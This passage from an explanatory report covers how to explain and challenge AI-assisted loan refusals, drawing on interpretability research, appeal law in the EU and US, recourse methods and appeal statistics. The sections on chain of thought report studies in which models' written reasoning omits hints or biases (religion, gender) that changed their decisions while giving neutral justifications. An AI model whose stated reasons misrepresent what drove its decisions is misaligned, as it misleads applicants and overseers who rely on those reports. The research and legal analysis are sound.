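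Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how much this would matter for a regulatory filing. It uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices on which competent analysts could differ:

- how to search for the circuit
- how to disable a component
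- which altered sentences to compare with
- how to score a circuit
- where to set the threshold that determines its size
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from a published implementation. One search method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of options, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file about which layers were most important and how many components were involved. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements was about 73.2 percent, calculated as 1 − Σp², where p is the share of analyses that lead to a given statement and the sum covers all the statements.

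The most common explanation, given in 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, given in 28.5 percent, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. Agreeing on some of the choices in advance would help only partly.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2 percent |
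| The same way of scoring circuits | 59.4 percent |
| Statements that leave out the circuit's size | 57.3 percent |
| Statements that leave out size, for circuits of equal size | 27.1 percent |

Mahale proposes that a provider should file a finding only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses agree, and tests thresholds of 80, 90 and 95 percent. No version of the statement met any of them. The headline figure is somewhat strict, because it counts two statements as different even if they disagree only about size. The last row measures outright contradiction better, and there more than one pair in four still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour came from. Circuits of equal size agreed more often than random ones, so the method finds something real. Mahale tested one small model on one task, and the rate for a model that reads bank statements could be higher or lower.

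### Evidence that a model uses a protected trait

Interpretability has produced firmer results on a narrower question, which is whether a trait such as race affects a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied this in hiring. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that signal different races and average the activations for each group.
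2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations that is associated with race.
3. During a real decision, move the activation along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. If the groups average 6 and 2, every candidate gets 4.
4. Compare the decisions with and without this change.

When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. They did so although the prompts told them not to discriminate, and they gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning. In the open models that Karvonen and Marks could edit, changing the race and gender directions usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The same change also reduced the bias when the only clue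 to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

For the loan, a similar experiment could show that the model represents something closely associated with race and that this affects its decisions on average. The representation alone would be weak evidence, because a model might represent gender, for example, only to write "Dear Ms". Even the editing experiment would not establish why the model refused this applicant. The direction might also include things that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood. If researchers find no such direction, the model may still represent race in a way their method can't detect.

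### What written reasons leave out

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues treat it as a faithful explanation only if each step affects the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the text includes every important cause. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, but apply this requirement less strictly because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. They estimate that 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought relied on it as a true account of how the model reached its answer.

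To test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

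In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6 percent, and one model's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. Because the results vary so much by model and classification method, no single error rate applies to chain of thought.

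Young also found that models often acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they give the user. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A bank that stores only the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgements.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They looked for traits that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, it treated the ratio as decisive in one application and as outweighed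 by good credit in the other, and did not mention religion in either. Five of the models favoured women without giving gender as a reason, and two favoured formally written applications.

Some of these pairs may have differed in unintended ways, and newer models may behave differently. But the explanation for either version of the application would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that version.

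Written reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to reach its answer. A model that adds up a year's income may write down subtotals and read them back, so the text is part of the calculation. An investigator can change a subtotal and see whether the recommendation changes. But Barez and colleagues point out that models sometimes correct a written mistake silently, and that an edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model's response to it proves little. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead trains a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from the model's internal activity.

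The bank could also ask the model to explain its decision afterward. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations helped other models predict what the first model would do, and for the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying edits that would change their own decisions, but that one way of prompting them made the explanations more like human ones and less faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating the explanation from a single run as definitive, because outputs vary.

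Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has first-hand knowledge of its own decisions. They trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

### Are human reasons any better?

Lenders have long relied on loan officers' stated reasons without testing whether they are true. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Models do something very similar in the hint experiments. A bank could argue that if a loan officer's reasons are good enough for a refusal letter, a model's should be too.

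Barez and colleagues give three replies. In important matters, people can check human reasons against other evidence, such as official documents. Training can lead a model to hide its aims, whereas people don't normally learn to separate what they say from what they think. And researchers may inspect a model's activations, which nobody may do at will with a person's thoughts.

The first two replies are not very convincing for loans. The bank can check a model's reasons against the same documents, and a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's religion knows not to write that down. The third is better, but different analysts can get different results from the tools it relies on. A more practical difference is that the bank can give a model the same file a hundred times with one fact changed, which is impossible with an officer. One model may also decide every application, so a hidden bias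 in it would affect far more people than one officer's would. So it is reasonable to require more checking of a model's reasons, even if officers' reasons are no more truthful.

### Refusal notices

In the United States, a notice refusing credit must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The model's written reasoning is an obvious source for this notice because, like an underwriter's notes, it dates from the time of the decision and names specific facts in plain words. An applicant could do nothing with a description of a circuit in the model's early layers. But the written reasoning may leave out a principal reason, for example if it mentions the applicant's card balance but not that their religion influenced the decision.

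The bank can test each written reason by changing that detail in the file and running it again. Suppose the reasons are the card balance and three recent enquiries. The bank runs the original file 30 times and gets 28 refusals. It gets four refusals when it changes the balance to zero, and 27 when it changes the three enquiries to one. The letter should then give the balance as a reason and leave out the enquiries. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full AI-run investigation at one or two dollars, so investigating 10,000 refusals a month would cost at most about $20,000. A few simple checks should cost less.

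To find reasons that the model left out, the bank would have to run tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues on many applications.

### Technical documentation

The AI Act requires technical documentation to describe the system's "general logic". A provider can print a scoring formula, but nobody designed the rules inside a language model, so a provider might file a circuit instead. Mahale's results are a good reason not to rely on one, since a second competent analyst could file the opposite statement. Even from a stable claim about layers, an authority could not learn whether the model treats irregular income as a risk. The comparison with human reasons doesn't help the provider, because the documentation describes a product and should be based on tests of that product.

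Experiments that edit a trait or compare paired applications are more suitable as evidence than circuits. The provider could report the size of the effect, the settings it fixed beforehand, and how often other reasonable settings gave the same result. It could still include a circuit as an exploratory finding if it reported how much the results differed between settings.

### Incident investigations

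An interpretability finding can give an investigator a useful lead before anyone has proved it. Suppose a loan agent refuses too many applicants with foreign names. Rerunning its steps, as Shah and Mahale propose, may show that one model call is responsible. Interpretability tools could then suggest what the model responded to in that call, and the investigator could test the suggestion by editing the prompt.

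It isn't clear that the interpretability tools add much to ordinary guesswork. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which such a tool had helped explain odd behaviour, and concluded that another model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. A wrong lead from a tool wastes time, and finding nothing may cause investigators to end an inquiry too early.

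Investigators can also read a model's written reasoning for leads, but they should check it as they would an employee's, because it can mention traits that didn't affect the decision and omit ones that did. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds but called them irrelevant in loan decisions.

### Evidence in court

US federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether standards govern its use. Circuit analysis does badly on error rates and standards. Mahale's 73.2 percent shows how easily an expert could try many settings and present a convenient result, though it is not an error rate, since nobody knows which statement is right. A court could reduce that risk by making both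 sides' experts agree on the settings before either sees a circuit. An experiment that edits a trait is easier to defend, because the other side can repeat it and measure the same effect.

The reasoning a model wrote when it made a decision is better evidence than an explanation it writes later for the trial. A secure log can prove that the reasoning text is genuine, but not that it accurately explains the decision. A loan officer's account may be no more accurate, but the officer gives it under oath and faces cross-examination, whereas questioning the model again only produces new text.

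For a single applicant, rerunning the file with one detail changed may be more persuasive than a circuit or the written reasons. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 80 of 100 runs, but only 30 of 100 when the applicant's stated religion is different. Apart from chance variation, at least 50 of the 80 refusals, or 62.5 percent, would not have happened with the other religion. This would be enough if the applicant has to show that religion more likely than not caused the refusal. The test is possible only if the bank has kept the complete file and can still run the same version of the model.

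## Challenging a decision and getting it changed

A refused applicant can seek a different decision by correcting a wrong figure, asking a person to reconsider, challenging the rule, or changing their own situation and applying again. Each route needs different evidence and relies on different law.

| What the applicant does | Example | Main EU law | Main US law | What changes if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
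| Corrects data | One of the three enquiries belongs to a stranger | GDPR, Article 16 | Fair Credit Reporting Act | The record, and perhaps the decision |
| Asks a person to reconsider | An inheritance would cover the loan | GDPR, Article 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No general federal right for credit | This decision |
| Attacks the rule | Five points per year of history shuts out recent immigrants | Discrimination law | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Fair Housing Act, state law | The rule, for everyone |
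| Changes their situation | Pays off the card | No specific right | No specific right | The next decision |

### Correcting the record

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American lender that relied on a credit file must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, usually by asking the company that reported the item. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify, including an enquiry that no one will confirm.

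Disputes of this kind often succeed. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with expert help. Around a quarter found an error that might have mattered, and four out of five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. But only about 5 percent of all participants saw their credit score rise enough to move them into a better risk category.

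After a correction, a refused applicant can have the agency notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months, but the act doesn't require those lenders to score the application again. The dispute process covers only the credit file, so the applicant can't use it to fix an income figure that a clerk miscopied from the application form.

Article 16 of the GDPR is broader, because it covers the bank's own data as well as the agency's. The normal time limit is one month, and the agency must generally pass the correction on to everyone who received the wrong figure. But the right concerns facts, and the CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017) that an exam candidate can't use it to correct wrong answers after the exam. By the same reasoning, the applicant can insist that the bank replace an incorrect 80, but can't use Article 16 to change the 540 on the ground that the formula is too harsh.

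### Asking a person to reconsider

When a company makes a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

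The EU's new consumer credit rules go further. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) lets the consumer get an explanation, put their view to the lender, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, even if an officer signed the refusal. Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell the consumer about a refusal without delay and, if it used automated processing, explain how to contest the decision.

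Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't state who must carry it out. It does limit the reviewer, because a bank may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. The reviewer could approve our applicant because of an inheritance that the formula ignored, but not out of sympathy. Article 18(7) may also make reviewers cautious, because a mistaken refusal costs the bank much less than a mistaken approval. If the bank approves a loan after a faulty assessment, it can't later cancel the agreement on that ground unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

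Member states had to adopt national rules under the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Austria adopted its rules through its Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Commission gave 16 states that were late, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to finish adopting their rules or risk a court case.

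The delay matters because a directive imposes no duties on a private bank until national law implements it. An applicant in Vienna can now demand a review under Austrian law, but one in a country that still has no implementing law must rely on the GDPR, which may not apply if an officer actually made the decision.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, sets stricter rules for reviews. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Article 18 of the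 credit directive gives a refused borrower no comparable deadline or compensation.

US federal law entitles credit applicants to reasons but gives them no general right to have a decision reconsidered. California comes closer, with rules for automated decisions that replace or largely replace human judgement. A business must let people opt out of such decisions, but it can usually offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the result instead. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Even then, the rules will help few borrowers, because California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including most of a bank's loan files.

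Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, went further by including rights to correct data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and work on a replacement continued after that. Applicants and lenders would need to check for later changes before relying on the 2024 text.

### Finding a change that would lead to approval

An applicant who accepts the refusal needs to know what to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to calculate this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Let x be the applicant's facts, f the model and y′ the desired output. The method looks for the facts x′ that minimise

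λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real situation. The method raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To compare years with percentages, it divides the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ.

Suppose these deviations are 10 thousand for income, 20 percentage points for utilisation, five years for history and one for enquiries. The applicant is 80 points short, and each of the following changes closes the gap exactly.

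| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| History from 2 to 18 years | 16 / 5 | 3.2 |
| Utilisation from 80 to 0 percent | 80 / 20 | 4.0 |
| Utilisation from 80 to 30 percent, enquiries from 3 to 0 | 50 / 20 + 3 / 1 | 5.5 |
| Income from 40 to 120 thousand | 80 / 10 | 8.0 |

The nearest counterfactual is to have 16 more years of credit history. This describes the model accurately, but an applicant could act on it only by waiting 16 years.

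Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu dealt with this in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). They look for an action a, meaning a set of changes, that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) contains only the actions open to this person. If nobody can add years of history on demand, the cheapest remaining option in the table is to pay off the card. For linear models like the bank's, their program finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists.

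Real actions also have side effects. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera therefore replaced x + a with the situation that would result from the action and its side effects (*Algorithmic Recourse*, 2021). Suppose the applicant owes 4,000 on a card with a limit of 5,000 and opens a second card with the same limit. Utilisation falls to 40 percent, which adds 40 points, but the application also adds an enquiry, which takes off 10. The score rises to 570 instead of 580.

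The side effects of a change can also help the applicant. The applicant can't delete genuine enquiries, but can wait until they no longer count as recent. If that takes a year, the credit history also grows to three years, and utilisation of 35 percent is enough: 600 + 40 − 35 + 15 − 0 = 620. The applicant would then have to repay 2,250 over the year, instead of 4,000 to qualify at once.

These calculations don't show whether the applicant should pay anything. If the 4,000 is someone else's debt that the agency put in the wrong file, correcting utilisation to 0 gives 620, just as paying off the card would. But the correction costs the applicant nothing and shows that the bank should have approved the loan in the first place. A letter that advises "reduce your card balance" could lead someone to look for money to pay a debt they should be disputing. The bank can avoid this by stating the recorded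 balance and where it came from.

### When the stated reasons lead nowhere

Lenders' letters usually list factors without calculating recourse. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether such lists help. They trained models on three public credit data sets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four factors that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. The changes had to respect obvious limits, for example that age can't fall and that lengthening an account history also makes the customer older.

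| Data and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | Nothing works | SHAP lists a factor that works | LIME does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| Home equity loans, boosted trees | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

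The table's figures are shares of refused applicants. In the first row, for 77.3 percent of them, SHAP listed no factor that would work on its own, but for 59 percent no such factor existed. Among those who could qualify with a single change, SHAP listed a useful factor for about 55 percent. The German result is much worse. Nearly three-quarters of applicants could qualify with a single change, and SHAP listed a useful factor for none of them.

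Removing factors that nobody can change, such as age, helped only partly, raising SHAP's figure in the first row from 22.7 to 29.7 percent.

A letter can name a factor that could change the decision and still mislead the applicant if it doesn't state how far or in which direction to change it. With a boosted-tree model, one applicant at 99 percent utilisation would qualify at 66 percent but not at 55. Another, who earned 4,100 a month, would qualify only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7 percent of the explanations in this test contained a factor that worked consistently past some threshold and in the direction most people would expect.

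Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by responsiveness, which is the share of a factor's possible values that would lead to approval. This guarantees that changing any listed factor can lead to approval, but the ranking depends on which values are treated as possible. In the loan example, only one of the 100 other whole-number values for utilisation leads to approval, so utilisation scores 1 percent. If income can be anything up to 200 thousand, in whole thousands, 81 of the 200 other values lead to approval, so income scores 40.5 percent. Raising that ceiling to a million lifts income's score to 88 percent, although tripling their income is no easier for the applicant. Cheon and colleagues describe the scores as upper bounds and suggest also accounting for how difficult each change would be.

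They also suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people who have no realistic way to get approved, and alert developers or regulators instead. The alert is a good idea, but it would be better to still give applicants the reasons and add that no realistic change would currently lead to approval. An American lender that withheld the reasons would break Regulation B, and the applicant would lose the chance to spot a wrong figure in the letter.

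### Too many options, and options that expire

Even with no change to credit history, 264 combinations of whole-number changes to income, utilisation and enquiries bring our applicant to exactly 620. The bank has to choose which to mention, and it doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to repay debt. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that this choice gives the decision-maker considerable power. For example, a bank that sells credit cards might prefer to recommend a second card. The bank can reduce the problem by offering several quite different options, or by letting applicants try out their own figures.

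The advice may also stop working before the applicant can follow it. Suppose the applicant pays off the card, but the bank has meanwhile raised the deduction per enquiry from 10 points to 12. The new score is 600 + 40 − 0 + 10 − 36 = 614, and the bank refuses again. An applicant who had cut utilisation to 30 percent and waited for the enquiries to lapse would still pass. If the bank had instead raised the deduction for utilisation to 1.2 points per percentage point, the first plan would pass with 620 and the second would fail with 614.

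Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju found in 2020 that updating a model can invalidate recourse given to people earlier. Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) responded with a method that looks for changes an applicant can make that would still work under the worst model update within a chosen range. For the loan, clearing the card and letting one enquiry lapse would still be enough under either revision, with scores of 626 and 630. This protection requires extra effort from the applicant and fails if the update is larger than expected.

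A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for six months. In the EU, it could not keep that promise if the new assessment showed that the applicant was unlikely to repay, so the letter would have to include that condition. The letter should at least give the date and version of the model behind the advice.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives a complaint about the card balance has to rerun the decision. A full log entry supplies the inputs and their sources, the model's version number, the pass mark, the original score and any action by staff. The reviewer also needs:

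- a working copy of that version of the model, including any steps that prepared the data
- the lending policy in force that day
- the applicant's evidence, such as a card statement from before the refusal
- relevant facts that the model didn't use
- the power to change the result

The reviewer should first reproduce the score of 540 from the recorded inputs. If the result differs, the record or the model version is wrong, and any further test would be unreliable. If it matches, the reviewer should change only the disputed figure and run the same version again. If the new score passes, the error caused the original failure. If it still fails, the reviewer should consider facts that the model did not use.

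A reviewer needs the original version of the model to judge whether the applicant's complaint was justified. After the change to 12 points per enquiry, the corrected application would score 614, so a reviewer who used only the current model would uphold a refusal that was wrong when the bank made it. The bank can still use the current model to help decide what to do now.

Some parts of a decision can't be rerun, such as a loan officer's impression of an interview. Brandes wants the record to identify these parts so that readers don't mistake a judgement for a calculation. The reviewer must judge them afresh, and should preferably be someone who didn't make the original decision. Article 18(4) of the credit directive requires lenders to document and keep the information they used, but it doesn't set a retention period, so a review may fail because the lender has deleted its logs.

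### How often appeals succeed

The largest body of evidence comes from online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to contest a moderation decision for free through the platform's own complaints system, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users had contested about 165 million decisions in roughly two years, and platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them.

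Users can also go to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed. Some of these reversals may have happened because the platform didn't supply the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, has reported this about its own cases.

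Few users appeal. Brandes reports that the public database listed more than 4.7 billion moderation decisions on 16 November 2026, so 165 million appeals is a small number, even though the two figures cover different periods. Users may lack the information they need to object. In Brandes's sample of 25 entries, 18 had no text explaining why the content broke the rule, though the notices sent to users may contain more.

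In American health insurance, people also appeal few refusals but often succeed when they do. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2024 private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those. In plans sold through HealthCare.gov in 2023, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

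People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so their success reveals little about everyone else, and 80.7 percent should not be read as an error rate. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth made a similar inference. It alleged that an algorithm for predicting patients' care needs was wrong 90 percent of the time, because more than 90 percent of appealed refusals had been reversed. By the complaint's own estimate, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed.

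Appeals reversed 9.3 percent of all Medicare Advantage refusals. The total share that deserved reversal could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to 97.8 percent, if every one of them was wrong. Even a refusal that was reversed may have been right on the information available at the time, since doctors often send extra documents with an appeal. The figures also combine human and automated decisions, so we can't tell from them whether software makes more mistakes than people do.

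Appeal statistics show that insurers themselves reversed hundreds of thousands of refusals after someone objected, but they cannot be used to estimate how many uncontested refusals were wrong. To estimate that, a bank could fully review a random sample of uncontested refusals. If 10 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate among all uncontested refusals would probably be between 2 and 8 percent.

### Challenging a pattern of decisions

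A challenge to one decision can sometimes overturn the rule behind it. The lender Svea Ekonomi used a scoring system that gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. It refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

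The loan formula contains no such input, but its five points per year of history may still disadvantage people who arrived in the country recently. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 long-term residents and 60 of 200 recent immigrants, which are approval rates of 60 and 30 percent. The gap is more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten applicants in each group, the same gap would be about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

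No individual explanation contains these numbers. Our applicant's letter can truthfully give a short credit history as a reason, and so can every other immigrant's. Pooling thousands of refusal letters wouldn't provide the numbers either, because approved applicants don't receive one and the letters don't state anyone's origin. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race or national origin for non-housing loans, so analysts often have to estimate them from surnames and addresses.

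The statistics also don't establish whether a gap is lawful. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose a measure that tries to separate acceptable causes of a gap from unacceptable ones. The lender first publishes a diagram of how a trait such as gender can affect its decisions and marks the routes it considers unacceptable. The measure is the share of decisions that would flip if gender changed but affected them only through those routes.

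In one of their simulations, the lender approved 32.1 percent of men and 25.5 percent of women, but the measure was zero because the whole gap came through routes marked as acceptable. When they added direct discrimination, the measure rose to 0.43. When they left the direct route out of the diagram, it fell to 0.012 and failed to detect the discrimination. Another test is hard to interpret because it used a penalty for being over 55 as a stand-in for gender, even though the simulation generated age independently of gender.

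A bank that marks credit history as acceptable would therefore get a clean result for the five points per year, regardless of their effect on immigrants. The diagram helps a challenger by making the bank's position explicit, but a court still has to decide whether that position is right.

#### The April 2026 change to Regulation B

For decades, Regulation B supported challenges based on such gaps under the disparate impact doctrine, or "effects test". According to NCLC, the old commentary recognised that a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with less disparity. For the loan, the bank would have had to show that history predicts repayment. The applicants could still have won by showing, for example, that rent payments predicted repayment equally well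 and excluded fewer immigrants.

The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed this route from the regulation. According to the new text, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral factor now violates the regulation only if it serves as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait.

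According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB mainly argued that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and contains no language about effects. The CFPB also argued that liability for effects could push lenders to balance racial groups, which might violate the Constitution. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had accepted such liability for 50 years, and that Congress had repeatedly amended the act without rejecting it. NCLC also relies on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to allow claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act.

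The wording of the credit act better supports the CFPB, because the act lacks the phrases about effects found in the housing act and the main employment discrimination statute, but the history better supports NCLC, including a Senate report that expressly endorsed the effects test for credit. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they could reject the new interpretation. They could do so in the National Fair Housing Alliance's pending lawsuit against the rule or in a borrower's claim under the credit act.

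Other laws still allow challenges based on effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, loans secured on a home and loans for home improvements. For other loans, a borrower may be able to use state law. Greenberg Traurig says the laws of New York and Illinois support such claims, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of that state's law on the day the CFPB published its rule. A lender that operates nationally therefore has good reason to measure its approval rates by group.

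The federal change also affects which records matter. Under the effects test, the important evidence was group approval rates and the results of testing alternative models. A claim under the new rule depends on why the bank chose the five points per year, so design documents, emails and records of rejected alternatives matter more. Large gaps in approval rates can still support an inference of intent, but they will rarely be enough without such records, which an applicant usually can't obtain before suing.

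In the EU, the bank would still have to justify the five points if someone established the disadvantage to an ethnic group. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they never applied for a loan. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision. Few of the Act's duties cover credit scoring until the high-risk rules apply to it in December 2027, so there are few breaches to complain about before then.
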